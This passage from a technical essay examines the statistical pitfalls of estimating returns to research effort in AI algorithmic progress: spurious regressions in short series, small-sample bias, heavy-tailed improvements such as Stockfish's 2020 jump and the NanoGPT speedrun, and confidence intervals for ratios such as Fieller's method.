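If two unrelated series each have ten observations and a serial correlation of 0.73, the measured correlation between them has a variance of about one third. A number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has the same variance, so a correlation of 0.9 would be unremarkable. Granger, Hyung and Jeon's *Spurious regressions with stationary series* confirms that false relationships also arise between series that always return to a fixed average, as long as their serial correlation is positive.

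### Why corrected standard errors are still too small

Economists often use Newey–West standard errors, which account for correlation between the errors of nearby years and give less weight to years further apart. With ρ = 0.6, the variance of an average should be about four times the uncorrected value. If the researcher includes correlations up to two years apart, the Newey–West weights multiply it by only 2.04, even when the correlations are exactly right. Including longer gaps would help in principle, but ten observations contain only five pairs from which to estimate the correlation between errors five years apart.

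The correlations won't be exactly right either. Kendall showed that the estimated serial correlation in a short series is too low on average, by approximately

(1 + 3ρ)/n

If the true ρ is 0.6, ten observations give an average estimate of 0.32. Putting 0.32 into the formula for effective sample size gives 5.2 instead of 2.5, which makes the standard error about 30 percent too small.

Diagnostic tests can miss the problem for the same reason. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which measures serial correlation in a regression's errors, is roughly 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the estimated correlation between successive errors. It is about 2 when there is no serial correlation and 1.36 when ρ is 0.32. With ten observations and one explanatory variable, the test finds no serial correlation when the statistic is above 1.32, so it would miss an estimated correlation of 0.32.

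Another approach, feasible generalised least squares, estimates ρ from the errors and uses it to transform the data so that the remaining errors are independent. Wu, You and Zou (2016), in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, compared it with Newey–West on unrelated series of 100 observations with ρ = 0.9. All their regressions included a time trend. Uncorrected standard errors produced false findings more than 40 percent of the time, Newey–West more than 30 percent and feasible generalised least squares less than 7 percent. Feasible generalised least squares did nearly as well with 50 observations, the shortest series they tried. With ten observations, however, it would badly underestimate ρ.

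### Small-sample bias in β

Kendall's result also affects β, because the growth regression uses past efficiency to explain the next gain. Substituting λ = rβ into the Jones law gives

ln(growth of A) = ln θ − β(ln A − r ln I)

The bracket measures efficiency relative to the level that current effort would support. After an unusually good year the bracket is larger, so growth slows and A drifts back towards its path. If m is the average gain in ln A per interval, a fraction ρ of roughly 1 − βm of any deviation remains after one interval. Underestimating ρ therefore means overestimating β.

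The bias arises because the regression has to estimate the path from the same few observations. The fitted path runs through the middle of the data, so a series that has wandered upwards seems to start below its path and end above it. Part of what was only wandering then looks like a return to the path. On average, β is too high by about

(1 + 3ρ)/(nm)

This version assumes that the regression estimates only a constant average. When it also estimates a trend, the numerator becomes 2 + 4ρ. The growth regression is closer to this case, because ln I behaves much like a trend.

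The table uses m = 1.10 (efficiency tripling each year) and true values of β = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and r = 1, so ρ = 0.45. The estimate of r is the known λ divided by the average estimate of β.

| Observations | β, constant only | r, constant only | β, with a trend | r, with a trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

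Dividing the decade into shorter intervals doesn't reduce the bias in β. The product nm is the total gain in ln A over the whole period, which stays at about 11 however finely the researcher divides it. But ρ rises towards 1, because less of a deviation disappears within a shorter interval. With a constant only, the bias rises from 0.21 with yearly data to 0.35 with monthly data. Reducing it requires a period with more total progress.

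The formulas assume that only random shocks to A move it off its path. Large swings in effort would also move A and make the bias smaller.

The table assumes that a researcher takes λ from elsewhere and divides it by a freely estimated β. If the regression estimates both, the bias pulls their ratio towards g_A/g_I, just as noise in A does, so the estimate of r is too low only if the true value exceeds g_A/g_I. If the researcher fixes λ within the regression, the trends largely determine β, little of the bias remains, and the estimate of r again depends mostly on the ratio of growth rates.

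### Taking logarithms of noisy growth

The growth regression also needs the logarithm of each year's gain, and random errors don't cancel in a logarithm. A gain overstated by 50 percent adds 0.41 to the logarithm, while one understated by 50 percent subtracts 0.69. If c is the typical relative error, the average logarithm is too low by about

c²/2

For c = 0.3 the bias is about −0.045, and for c = 0.5 it is about −0.125. (At 0.5 the approximation is already poor, and the next term in the expansion adds roughly another −0.05.)

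A constant bias only lowers the estimate of θ, which doesn't affect r. The estimated slopes change if the relative error changes over time. Suppose the relative error rises from 0.2 to 0.6 over a decade because developers publish less about their training runs. The bias then goes from −0.02 to −0.18, which looks like a slowdown. If ln A rose by 10 over that decade, the estimate of β increases by only about 0.016. In a field where ln A rose by 2, the estimate increases by 0.08, which lowers the estimate of r from 1 to 0.86 if λ is known to be 0.5.

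The relative error can also depend on growth. If the absolute error is always 0.25, it is half of a gain of 0.5 but a quarter of a gain of 1.0. The logarithm is therefore underestimated more in the slow year, and the gap between the two years' logarithms grows from 0.69 to about 0.79. This raises λ and β by about 14 percent each and leaves their ratio nearly unchanged.

Periods without growth are a bigger problem, because zero has no logarithm. Three of the seven year-to-year changes in the AlexNet efficiency record between the end of 2012 and the end of 2019 are zero, since no model beat the record in 2013, 2015 or 2016. A regression could use only the other four.

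A very small gain is almost as troublesome. If the recorded gain in the last of ten years is 0.01 instead of 1.10, its logarithm falls by 4.7. With λ fixed, that one observation raises the estimate of β by about 0.23.

Researchers can handle years with zero or negative growth, for which the logarithm of growth is undefined, in three ways, each with a drawback. Dropping those years leaves only the more successful ones. Using longer intervals leaves fewer observations and, as Erdil and colleagues point out, conflicts with the need to keep effort nearly constant within each interval. Fitting growth itself instead of its logarithm allows zero and negative values, but then the years with the fastest growth can dominate the fit.

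### Differencing and detrending

The oldest remedy for false relationships is to regress the yearly changes in one series on the yearly changes in the others, instead of using their levels. In Granger and Newbold's simulations with one explanatory variable, this reduced the rate of false findings from 76 percent to 8 percent. It worked less well when each series was a random walk plus independent noise, which fairly describes efficiency measured with error. The rate then ranged from 7 to 13 percent, depending on the number of explanatory variables.

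Granger and Newbold also describe a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962, which had about as few observations as the AI series. It used autonomous expenditure and the money stock as explanatory variables. The R², adjusted for the number of variables, was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes. Granger and Newbold recommend estimating both versions and interpreting them together, and warn against treating differencing as a universal solution.

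Differencing makes r harder to estimate. Under the Jones law, growth in A depends on the level of effort, so the slope between yearly changes in ln A and ln I does not estimate r. Differencing the growth regression is worse, because an unusually good year raises an explanatory variable (the previous gain in A) and lowers the outcome (the change in log growth). With the values in the table, the estimated β would be about 1.2 instead of 0.5 even in a very long series. Differencing also makes attenuation worse if effort is measured with error.

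Adding the calendar year as an explanatory variable removes a shared straight-line trend. For Wu and colleagues' series without serial correlation, this cut the rate of false findings from 100 percent to about 5 percent. It is less effective for random walks, because a straight line fits them too well. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that a random walk with no trend has an R² of about 0.44 when regressed on time, whatever its length, and that pairs of random walks still show false correlations after detrending. In the ten-year example, detrending also removes more than 99 percent of the variation in ln I, leaving very little from which to estimate the effect of effort.

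### Cointegration tests

Two drifting series are cointegrated if some combination of them keeps returning to a fixed average. The Jones law implies that efficiency and effort are cointegrated, because ln A − r ln I returns to its average whenever β is positive. Whelan explains that a regression in levels then works unusually well. Its error shrinks even faster than 1/n, while the error of an ordinary regression shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the series are not cointegrated, the same regression can be meaningless, and a cointegration test is supposed to distinguish the two cases.

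A common test works as follows:

1. Regress ln A on ln I and calculate the errors.
2. Regress each year's change in the error on the previous year's error. A negative slope means that the errors tend to return to zero.
3. Divide the slope by its standard error and compare the result with a special cut-off.

The special cut-off is necessary because the regression in step 1 fits the line that makes the errors as small as possible, so the errors can appear to return to zero even when the series are unrelated. For two drifting series, the 5 percent cut-off is about −3.4 in long samples and about −4 with ten observations.

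With a decade of data, the test is unlikely to reach that cut-off. If the errors return to zero with a serial correlation of 0.6, the statistic is roughly minus the square root of the effective sample size, or −√2.5 ≈ −1.6. Small-sample bias typically moves it to between −2 and −3, but the bias has a similar effect when there is no relationship. By this rough calculation, the test would need about 35 yearly observations to detect a true relationship half the time.

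Unit-root tests, which check whether a single series is a random walk, have the same problem. A researcher who runs one on ten observations to decide whether to difference them will usually fail to reject a random walk, even if the series isn't one. Failing a cointegration test with ten years of data is therefore not evidence against the Jones law.

### Bias correction and the bootstrap

A researcher can also reverse Kendall's bias. Solving his approximation for the true value gives

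corrected ρ = (n × estimated ρ + 1)/(n − 3)

The correction multiplies the standard error by n/(n − 3), which is 1.05 with 60 observations, 1.18 with 20 and 1.43 with ten. In the table's example with a constant only, the uncorrected β from ten observations is too high by 0.21 on average and has a standard error of about 0.26, for a typical total error of 0.33. The corrected estimate has almost no bias, but its standard error is 0.37, so the correction makes the typical error slightly larger with ten observations. The correction can also push ρ above 1, which makes β negative and r meaningless.

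Bootstrapping by drawing individual years at random destroys their order. Xie and Zhu prove that when the series are long, tests based on this resampling still almost always indicate a relationship between unrelated random walks. Drawing blocks of consecutive years preserves some of the order, but a ten-year series has only eight different three-year blocks, and they overlap heavily.

A parametric bootstrap simulates whole histories from a fitted model, so it preserves the order of the observations and reproduces small-sample bias. But the researcher has to specify how the shocks behave. Ten observations can't show whether the shocks are independent, how large the rare ones are or whether their size changes over time.

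### Testing whether effort matters

The parametric bootstrap is most useful for comparing the full Jones law with a version in which λ = 0. In that version, growth may still slow as ideas get harder to find, but effort has no effect. If the full model doesn't fit clearly better, the data provide no evidence that the chosen measure of effort influences progress.

The standard comparison, a likelihood-ratio test, doubles the improvement in the log of the probability that the model assigns to the data. The improvement is significant at the 5 percent level if the result exceeds 3.84. Erdil and colleagues note that this cut-off is approximate in finite samples. With 66 observations and independent normal errors, the false-positive rate is about 6 percent. With ten observations, it is about 11 percent, and lowering it to 5 percent would require a cut-off of about 5.9.

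Small-sample bias adds to the problem because past efficiency is one of the explanatory variables. Suppose efficiency triples every year apart from random variation, so that λ and β are both zero. With ten observations, the approximation for series with a trend gives an average estimate of 0.55 for β. The estimate of λ must then be about 0.55 × 1.58 ≈ 0.87 to fit the trend in A. The result looks like a Jones law with r = 1.58, although effort has no effect. The approximation tends to understate the bias near ρ = 1. The standard error of λ in this example is about 0.48, so its estimate is on average nearly two standard errors above zero.

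The parametric bootstrap allows for this bias:

1. Fit the model with λ = 0 and the full model, and record how much better the full model fits.
2. Simulate several thousand histories from the model with λ = 0, using the recorded path of effort.
3. Fit both models to each simulated history.
4. Calculate how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

If that happens in fewer than 5 percent of the simulated histories, the researcher can reject λ = 0, provided the assumed shocks are realistic.

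This procedure corrects the false-positive rate, but with so few observations the test would usually miss a real effect. If the true λ is 0.5 and the true r is 1.58, the same approximation gives an average estimate for λ of about 1.2 from ten observations. If effort has no effect, it gives about 0.9. The difference is smaller than the standard error.

Another way to compare the models is to fit both to the earlier data and see which better predicts the rest. Erdil and colleagues did this for Stockfish, holding back the last fifth of the data. With ten years of annual data, holding back a fifth would leave only two observations to test the predictions against.

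Of the seven series described earlier, only those for Stockfish and US productivity are long enough for any of these comparisons, and only Stockfish passes. In the other five fields, the version with λ = 0 can reproduce the single known growth rate exactly.

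## Large, rare improvements

If most of a field's progress comes from a few large improvements, its average growth rate over a decade depends mainly on how many of them happened to fall within that decade. Perfect measurements of efficiency and research effort would not remove this uncertainty. Measuring every month instead of every year would not remove it either, because 120 monthly observations of 12 improvements still contain only 12 improvements.

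### Counting improvements instead of years

Suppose improvements arrive at random at a constant average rate, and a decade contains N of them on average. Each adds some amount to ln A, with an average of μ and a standard deviation of cμ. The number c, called the coefficient of variation, measures how unequal the improvements are. Total progress averages Nμ, and its variance has two parts:

- Differences in size contribute Nc²μ².
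- The number of improvements also varies from one decade to another. With random arrivals its variance is N, which contributes Nμ².

Adding the two, taking the square root and dividing by Nμ gives the relative error of total progress:

√((1 + c²)/N)

With 12 improvements and c = 1.5, the relative error is √(3.25/12) ≈ 52 percent. With 82 improvements and c = 1, it is √(2/82) ≈ 16 percent. If efficiency triples and research input doubles each year, r is 1.58, with a standard error of 0.82 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

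N improvements of unequal size give only as much information as N/(1 + c²) equal ones, which is about 3.7 for the 12 improvements and 41 for the 82. For an actual list of improvements with logarithmic sizes x, this effective number is (Σx)²/Σx², and the relative error is 1 divided by the square root of that number.

The six AlexNet records, for example, contain five improvements. The largest, GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain, accounts for 39 percent of the total on the logarithmic scale. The effective number of improvements is 3.8, so the growth rate of 0.54 a year has a standard error of about 0.28. The line fitted to the same records had a standard error of only 0.04 because that figure measures how closely the points follow the line, not how much growth might have differed in another seven years.

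The formula changes if improvements don't arrive at random. If they are evenly spaced, the 1 in the numerator disappears, and the two errors fall to 43 and 11 percent. If they come in clusters, as when good years follow one another, the errors are larger than with random arrivals.

### How much the transformer contributed

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes two sets of experiments on the changes behind progress in language models between 2012 and 2023. In the first, the researchers took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured the computation needed to reach the same loss. The differences were modest:

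- Rescaling the network's internal signals before each layer instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain.
- AdamW, a method for adjusting parameters during training, gave 1.67-fold over an older method.
- A newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44-fold.
- A newer activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input, gave 1.17-fold.
- The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 percent.

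Multiplying separately measured gains can overstate their combined effect. For four changes made since 2017, the separate results predict a combined gain of 3.55-fold, but the fitted curves for the old and new designs differ by only 1.33-fold. In individual training runs, the difference was 2.7-fold.

In the second set, the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Each model type's loss above an estimated minimum was proportional to computation raised to a power, which was −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. A transformer without the four newer components had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those components hardly affect how the gain grows with scale.

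The researchers then extended these curves to a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² operations.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| More training text relative to model size | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The total corresponds to a growth rate of 0.74, or 2.1-fold a year. (The figure of more than 20,000-fold that Epoch AI discussed in February 2026 is for a larger training run and predates the current version of the paper.) The effective number of improvements is 1.8, which implies a relative error of 75 percent.

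With so few events, a standard error describes the possible outcomes poorly. Suppose a change as large as the transformer arrives once every 11 years on average. Then 37 percent of 11-year periods would contain none, 37 percent would contain one and 26 percent would contain at least two. If research input doubled every year and the other gains stayed the same, r would be 0.30 with no such change, 1.06 with one and 1.8 with two.

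The 352-fold gain is an extrapolation. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gives total gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If input doubles yearly, r would range from 0.81 to 1.38. The two largest changes still account for most of the gain across that range. The exponents could also be wrong for reasons this test doesn't cover. The researchers acknowledge that searching more thoroughly for good LSTM settings might have improved how LSTMs scale.

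The transformer's advantage also grew over time. It was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of computation and increased as companies trained larger models. In one of the paper's examples, the transformer's design stays the same, but each year's model uses more computation. The efficiency gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at twofold when measured against a standard transformer.

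A smooth efficiency curve is therefore weak evidence of many independent improvements. If ten yearly gains all come from running one invention at larger scale, they are closer to one observation than to ten. Using the 63 percent to calculate r would also attribute gains from larger training runs to research effort.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A much longer list of improvements comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counts 82 records from May 2024 to April 2026, with a total speed-up of 33-fold. The first record is the 45-minute starting time, so the list contains 81 improvements. Because the contest measures time, its gains include code that runs faster on the chips as well as methods that need fewer operations.

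Improvements to *modded-nanogpt* varied widely in size. The first five training times in the project's public log are 45, 31.4, 24.9, 22.3 and 15.2 minutes, so each of the first four improvements cut the time by 10 to 32 percent. METR reports that training time fell by 57 percent after record 19, with no single cut above 8 percent. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives the sizes of several later steps.

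| Improvement | Cut in training time | Logarithmic size |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle of known techniques, including a new activation function | 32% | 0.38 |
| Tuned learning rate and new position encoding | 30% | 0.36 |
| FlexAttention, a software tool | 30% | 0.36 |
| Muon, a new optimiser | 21% | 0.23 |
| Refinements to Muon | 10% | 0.11 |
| Newer version of PyTorch | 8% | 0.08 |
| Connections that skip layers | 8% | 0.08 |
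| 11 other improvements up to record 19 | 65% in all | 1.05 in all |
| 63 improvements after record 19 | 57% in all | 0.84 in all |

The first 18 improvements account for 76 percent of the logarithmic gain, and the three largest account for 31 percent. Even if the 11 improvements in the second-last row and the 63 in the last row were equal in size within each row, c would be about 1.7. The effective number of improvements is therefore at most 21, and the relative error is at least 22 percent, compared with 16 percent for 82 improvements with c = 1.

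| Record | Improvements | Share of the largest | Effective number | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2 large changes and a remainder | 72% | 1.8 | 75% |
| AlexNet accuracy, 2012–2019 | 5 | 39% | 3.8 | 51% |
| NanoGPT, all records | 81 | 11% | at most 21 | at least 22% |
| NanoGPT, after record 19 | 63 | at most 10% | 10 to 63 | 13% to 31% |

Some large improvements required little originality. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speed-up, by how original each idea was. Changes rated shallow or moderate account for about 21-fold of that, or 89 percent on the logarithmic scale. Adopting FlexAttention mostly meant switching to a newly released tool, but it cut training time by more than Muon, a product of original research that developers have since used in far larger models. Ideas imported directly from elsewhere account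 for 6.7-fold of the speed-up, so the timing of many gains depended on research outside the contest.

This affects r because the measured effort leaves out that outside research. METR used interviews and a language model's estimates of working time to estimate that a 1 percent speed-up cost roughly $200 in labour before record 19 and $2,500 after it, but it considers these figures very uncertain. If we take them at face value, assume λ = 1 and compare the midpoints of the two periods, β is about 1.4 and r about 0.7.

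Within the later period alone, the cost of a 1 percent speed-up hardly changed while training time roughly halved, which implies a β near zero and an r too large to estimate. METR doubts that the cost would stay this stable over a wider range. The rise in cost at record 19 is also poor evidence that ideas suddenly became harder to find, because contestants had already used up many of the known techniques that others had paid to develop.

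### Heavy tails

The relative-error formula assumes that the sizes of improvements have a finite variance. This may be false if very large improvements are not rare enough. Suppose the chance that an improvement exceeds size x falls in proportion to x^(−α) for large x. With α = 1.5, improvements larger than 2x are only 2.8 times rarer than improvements larger than x. The variance is infinite for any α below 2, and the c calculated from a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows.

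The average still settles down if α exceeds 1, but more slowly than usual. The sum of n such improvements has a typical spread proportional to n^(1/α). Dividing by n gives the error of the average, which shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1 − 1/α))

The exponent α is also the stability index of stable distributions. A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws has the same shape as a single draw, apart from its location and scale. The normal distribution is the stable distribution with α = 2. For α below 2 the standard error is infinite, so "error" here means the width of an interval.

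| α | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | n^(−0.50) | 4 times as much |
| 1.8 | n^(−0.44) | 4.8 times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 8 times as much |
| 1.2 | n^(−0.17) | 64 times as much |

Heavy tails also make past records a poor guide to the largest future improvement. If conditions don't change, the next decade's largest improvement has an even chance of exceeding the last decade's, whatever the distribution. With α = 1.5, it has about a 26 percent chance of being more than twice as large. If sizes instead follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, and each decade has 80 improvements, that chance is only about 2 percent.

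A short history can't determine α either. An estimate based on the ten largest improvements has a standard error of about α/√10, or 0.47 if α is 1.5, so it could hardly distinguish 1.2 from 2. Real improvements presumably have some maximum size, so the usual square-root rule would eventually apply again, but a decade of data may be far too little for that.

### The 2020 jump in Stockfish

Of the software fields in this literature, only Stockfish has enough observations to fit a heavy-tailed model. Most of the 255 recorded changes in its efficiency were small, but efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced a lightweight neural network to evaluate board positions.

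Erdil and colleagues modelled progress as a Lévy process, which can combine a steady drift, small continuous fluctuations and sudden jumps. Research effort, measured by daily test games, sets the pace of the process. If H is the total of I^λ over a short interval, the change in A^β/β over that interval has

- a drift proportional to H, and
- a random spread proportional to H^(1/α).

The spread therefore shrinks relative to the drift as H^(−(1 − 1/α)), which is the same rate as before but with research effort in place of the number of improvements.

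The model uses stable processes with large jumps only upward, because the series was skewed and discontinuous. Normal fluctuations would force the mean change to equal the median change, and a jump could then bias the estimates of λ and β. The normal model is a special case of the stable one, so fitting the stable model to the data could have produced a normal one.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
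|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

A rough 95 percent interval for r runs from 0.53 to 1.12, which includes the threshold of 1. The estimate of λ differs significantly from 0, with a p-value of 0.004. When Erdil and colleagues predicted the last fifth of the data from the rest, the model with an effect of effort assigned the held-out data about 16 times the probability that the model without one did. This is a difference in log probability of 2.79 nats, a small advantage over roughly 50 observations.

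The data were deliberately split so that the 2020 jump fell in the part used for fitting. With an earlier split, both models estimated an α close to 2 and assigned large jumps almost no probability. The comparison then depended on which model happened to have the slightly lower α and therefore assigned the jump a higher probability. The choice makes sense, but it required knowing where the jump was, so the test was not a fully blind prediction.

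The ratio of growth rates, 0.55/0.23 ≈ 2.4, is more than ten standard errors higher. Stockfish may have been far from its steady path, which could explain why the two methods differ this much. Research input doubled about every three years, and with λ = 0.392, closing half of any gap from the path would take nearly eight of the 11 years.

The standard error of 0.15 also assumes that the model represents randomness correctly. In one version of the model, luck is independent for each unit of research, while in another, all research under way at the same moment shares the same luck. Erdil and colleagues found that this choice substantially affects the estimates of λ, β and r. The data also contain only one very large jump. Resampling the observations can omit or repeat that jump, but can't produce a larger one.

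Removing the jump would affect each method differently. Under the division method, removing a jump of logarithmic size J from a T-year series lowers r by J/(T × g_I). If the jump doubled efficiency, r would fall from 2.4 to about 2.1. In a regression with normal errors, a large gain late in the series makes growth seem to hold up better as efficiency rises, so removing it would usually raise β and lower r if λ is fixed.

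The jump has much less influence on λ and β in the stable model than it would with normal errors. With normal errors, an observation's pull on the fitted drift grows in proportion to its distance from the centre, while with α = 1.5 the pull of a very distant observation is about 2.5 divided by that distance. At ten times the typical fluctuation, the pull is 10 with normal errors and 0.25 in the stable model. But this one observation out of 255 largely determines how heavy the estimated tail is. Removing it would push α towards 2, as the earlier split shows, and the model would then predict far too few jumps.

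Replacing a program's methods is part of research progress, so deleting the 2020 jump removes real progress from the estimate. But if such a jump happens only once in 50 years, an 11-year average that includes it overstates the usual rate. A researcher can report the result with and without the jump, along with how often similar jumps would have to occur for each result to be right. Even in simulations from the fitted stable model, jumps like the one in 2020 were uncommon.

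### When small gains average out

Many small improvements can give a fairly precise growth rate. In the later part of the NanoGPT contest, METR found that average progress per hour of work was very stable, although individual contributions varied. A growth rate estimated from the 63 improvements in that period has a relative error of 13 percent if they were all equal and 31 percent if they were as unequal as the 8 percent limit allows. With 200 equal improvements, the error would be 7 percent.

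This averaging works only if no single improvement supplies much of the total and the improvements don't share a cause. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program. It found roughly 20 that worked together, for a total gain of about 11 percent. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of agents to find the improvements within its reach and then stall. If every generation finds 20 equal improvements, 200 improvements amount to ten independent events, and the error rises from 7 to 32 percent. They still expect overall progress to look smooth, partly because companies release new models often.

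Small gains are also harder to distinguish from measurement noise. When METR had AI agents work on the NanoGPT program, the raw results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed progress, but repeated tests of their final programs showed none. A list of many tiny improvements is only informative if someone has tested each one enough times to distinguish it from noise.

Progress in the speedrun may also be smoother than in AI research generally. METR chose the speedrun partly because its progress had been regular. The contest keeps the hardware and target loss fixed, so it can't measure how an idea's benefits grow in much larger training runs. It also began years after the invention of the transformer. If changes that large arrive once a decade on average, a two-year contest has about an 82 percent chance of including none.

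For language models as a whole, small gains could account for progress that the architecture experiments missed. The trend in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold gain, about 6.5 times the total of 3,360-fold. Even if very many tiny improvements made up the whole difference, the effective number would rise only from 1.8 to 2.7, and the relative error would still be about 60 percent.

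Better training data could further strengthen the case for averaging. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho points out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than changes whose benefits depend on scale. If data quality improved through many independent steps, and those steps account for gains now credited to the transformer, the estimate of the growth rate is more precise than the architecture experiments suggest. Testing this would require retraining models of different sizes on older and newer datasets, as the architecture experiments did with older and newer designs.

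## Dividing one uncertain growth rate by another

Every estimate of r divides one uncertain number by another, either g_A by g_I or λ by β. An error in the denominator affects the estimate differently from an error in the numerator. If the denominator could be close to zero, the estimate may not have a meaningful standard error.

### Why ratios misbehave

The estimated growth rates are ĝ_A and ĝ_I, and their standard errors are s_A and s_I. If both estimates are 1.1 (tripling each year), the estimate of r is 1. If s_I is 0.2 and true input growth is two standard errors below the estimate, at 0.7, r is 1.57. If it is two standard errors above, at 1.5, r is 0.73. Errors of the same size therefore raise r by 0.57 or lower it by 0.27, which gives the distribution of r a long upper tail.

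The ratio's distribution has a much heavier tail when the denominator may be near zero. If the errors in ĝ_I are normally distributed, a value between 0.0005 and 0.001 is about half as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.002, but it produces a ratio about twice as large. Both ranges therefore add about the same amount to the average ratio. Infinitely many such ranges, each half as wide as the last, lie between there and zero, so the sum grows without limit. As Franz explains in *Ratios* (2007), a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has neither a mean nor a variance.

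This hardly matters if the denominator is far from zero. With ĝ_I = 1.1 and s_I = 0.2, zero is 5.5 standard errors away, and an ordinary standard error describes nearly all of the distribution. With s_I = 0.5, an estimate centred on 1.1 would be negative about 1.4 percent of the time.

In the extreme case, where two independent normal estimates both have true values of zero, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, and the average of a thousand such ratios varies as much as a single one. Regressions for r can come close to this case because λ and β may both be hard to distinguish from zero in a short trending series.

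For similar reasons, dividing average efficiency growth by average input growth is safer than calculating a ratio for each year and averaging the ratios. In a year when efficiency doubles and research input grows by 2 percent, the ratio is 35, which would dominate a ten-year average. In Franz's simulations, intervals based on averaged ratios could become less reliable as the sample grew from 20 to 500, because the average was biased.

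### The delta method

The most common approximation, the delta method, assumes that small errors change the ratio along a straight line. If ĝ_A is too high by a and ĝ_I is too high by b, the estimated ratio r̂ is too high by about (a − r̂b)/ĝ_I. Its standard error is therefore about

(1/ĝ_I) × √(s_A² − 2r̂ s_AI + r̂² s_I²)

Here s_AI is the covariance of the two errors, which is positive if the estimates tend to be too high or too low together.

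If s_A is 0.3, the other numbers stay the same and the covariance is zero, the standard error of r is √(0.09 + 0.04)/1.1 ≈ 0.33, and the 95 percent interval is 1 ± 0.64, or 0.36 to 1.64. Treating input growth as exact would give a narrower interval of 0.47 to 1.53.

The delta-method interval is always finite and symmetric, even though the distribution of r is skewed. Franz recommends it for 95 percent intervals only if the denominator is more than three times its standard error. In one published dataset he reanalysed, the denominator was barely distinguishable from zero. The delta method and two other common methods gave upper limits below 10 for the ratio, while the exact method gave 498.

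### Fieller's interval

The exact method comes from the statistician Edgar Fieller, who avoided dividing the two estimates. It tests every possible value of r in turn:

1. Pick a candidate value of r. If it is correct, g_A − r g_I is zero.
2. Calculate ĝ_A − rĝ_I from the estimates. Its variance is s_A² − 2r s_AI + r² s_I².
3. Keep the candidate if the result is within t standard errors of zero.

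The interval is the set of all values of r that satisfy

(ĝ_A − rĝ_I)² ≤ t²(s_A² − 2r s_AI + r² s_I²)

For a 95 percent interval, t is 1.96 in large samples. With five independent years of data there are four degrees of freedom, and t is 2.78. The procedure then amounts to calculating (growth of A) − r × (growth of I) for each year, using a candidate value of r, and testing whether the five results average zero. The true r passes this test 95 percent of the time, so the values that pass form a 95 percent confidence set. The 95 percent figure is exact if the yearly growth rates are normally distributed.

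Multiplying out the squares gives a quadratic in r:

(ĝ_I² − t²s_I²) r² − 2(ĝ_A ĝ_I − t²s_AI) r + (ĝ_A² − t²s_A²) ≤ 0

In the example with t = 1.96, the inequality is 1.056r² − 2.42r + 0.864 ≤ 0, which holds for r between 0.44 and 1.85. With four degrees of freedom, the interval widens to between 0.23 and 2.45.

The table compares the two methods and shows what happens when the errors are correlated or s_I is twice as large.

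| Case | Delta method, t = 1.96 | Fieller, t = 1.96 | Delta method, 4 degrees of freedom | Fieller, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No covariance | 0.36 to 1.64 | 0.44 to 1.85 | 0.09 to 1.91 | 0.23 to 2.45 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the errors | 0.53 to 1.47 | 0.53 to 1.54 | 0.33 to 1.67 | 0.31 to 1.86 |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 0.22 to 1.78 | 0.39 to 2.12 | −0.10 to 2.10 | 0.19 to 3.01 |
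| No covariance, s_I = 0.4 | 0.11 to 1.89 | 0.40 to 3.67 | −0.26 to 2.26 | above 0.21, or below about −100 |

In the first row, the delta method mainly puts the interval too low. The interval excludes r = 1.8, although ĝ_A − 1.8ĝ_I is only 1.9 standard errors from zero. In the last row, the standard error of input growth is 36 percent of its value, just beyond Franz's limit. Fieller's upper limit has doubled to 3.67, while the delta method's has hardly moved. With four degrees of freedom, Fieller's interval has no upper limit.

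Positive covariance narrows the interval because errors in the same direction partly cancel when one estimate is divided by the other. The estimates could covary positively if an AI boom raised both efficiency growth and hiring above their long-run averages in the same years. Negative covariance widens the interval, and could arise if researchers infer both efficiency and experimental compute from estimates of training computation. If they underestimate how fast training computation grew, they will overestimate efficiency growth and underestimate input growth.

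The covariance is usually unknown, so a cautious alternative is to find a separate interval for each growth rate and divide their endpoints. The range for r then runs from (lowest g_A)/(highest g_I) to (highest g_A)/(lowest g_I). If each interval has 95 percent coverage and contains only positive values, this range has at least 90 percent coverage whatever the correlation, as von Luxburg and Franz show in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007). The method also works with asymmetric intervals. For language models, the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues puts g_A between 0.58 and 1.85. If g_I is 1.1 with a standard error of 0.2, its interval is 0.71 to 1.49, and the range for r is 0.39 to 2.6.

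### When the interval has no end

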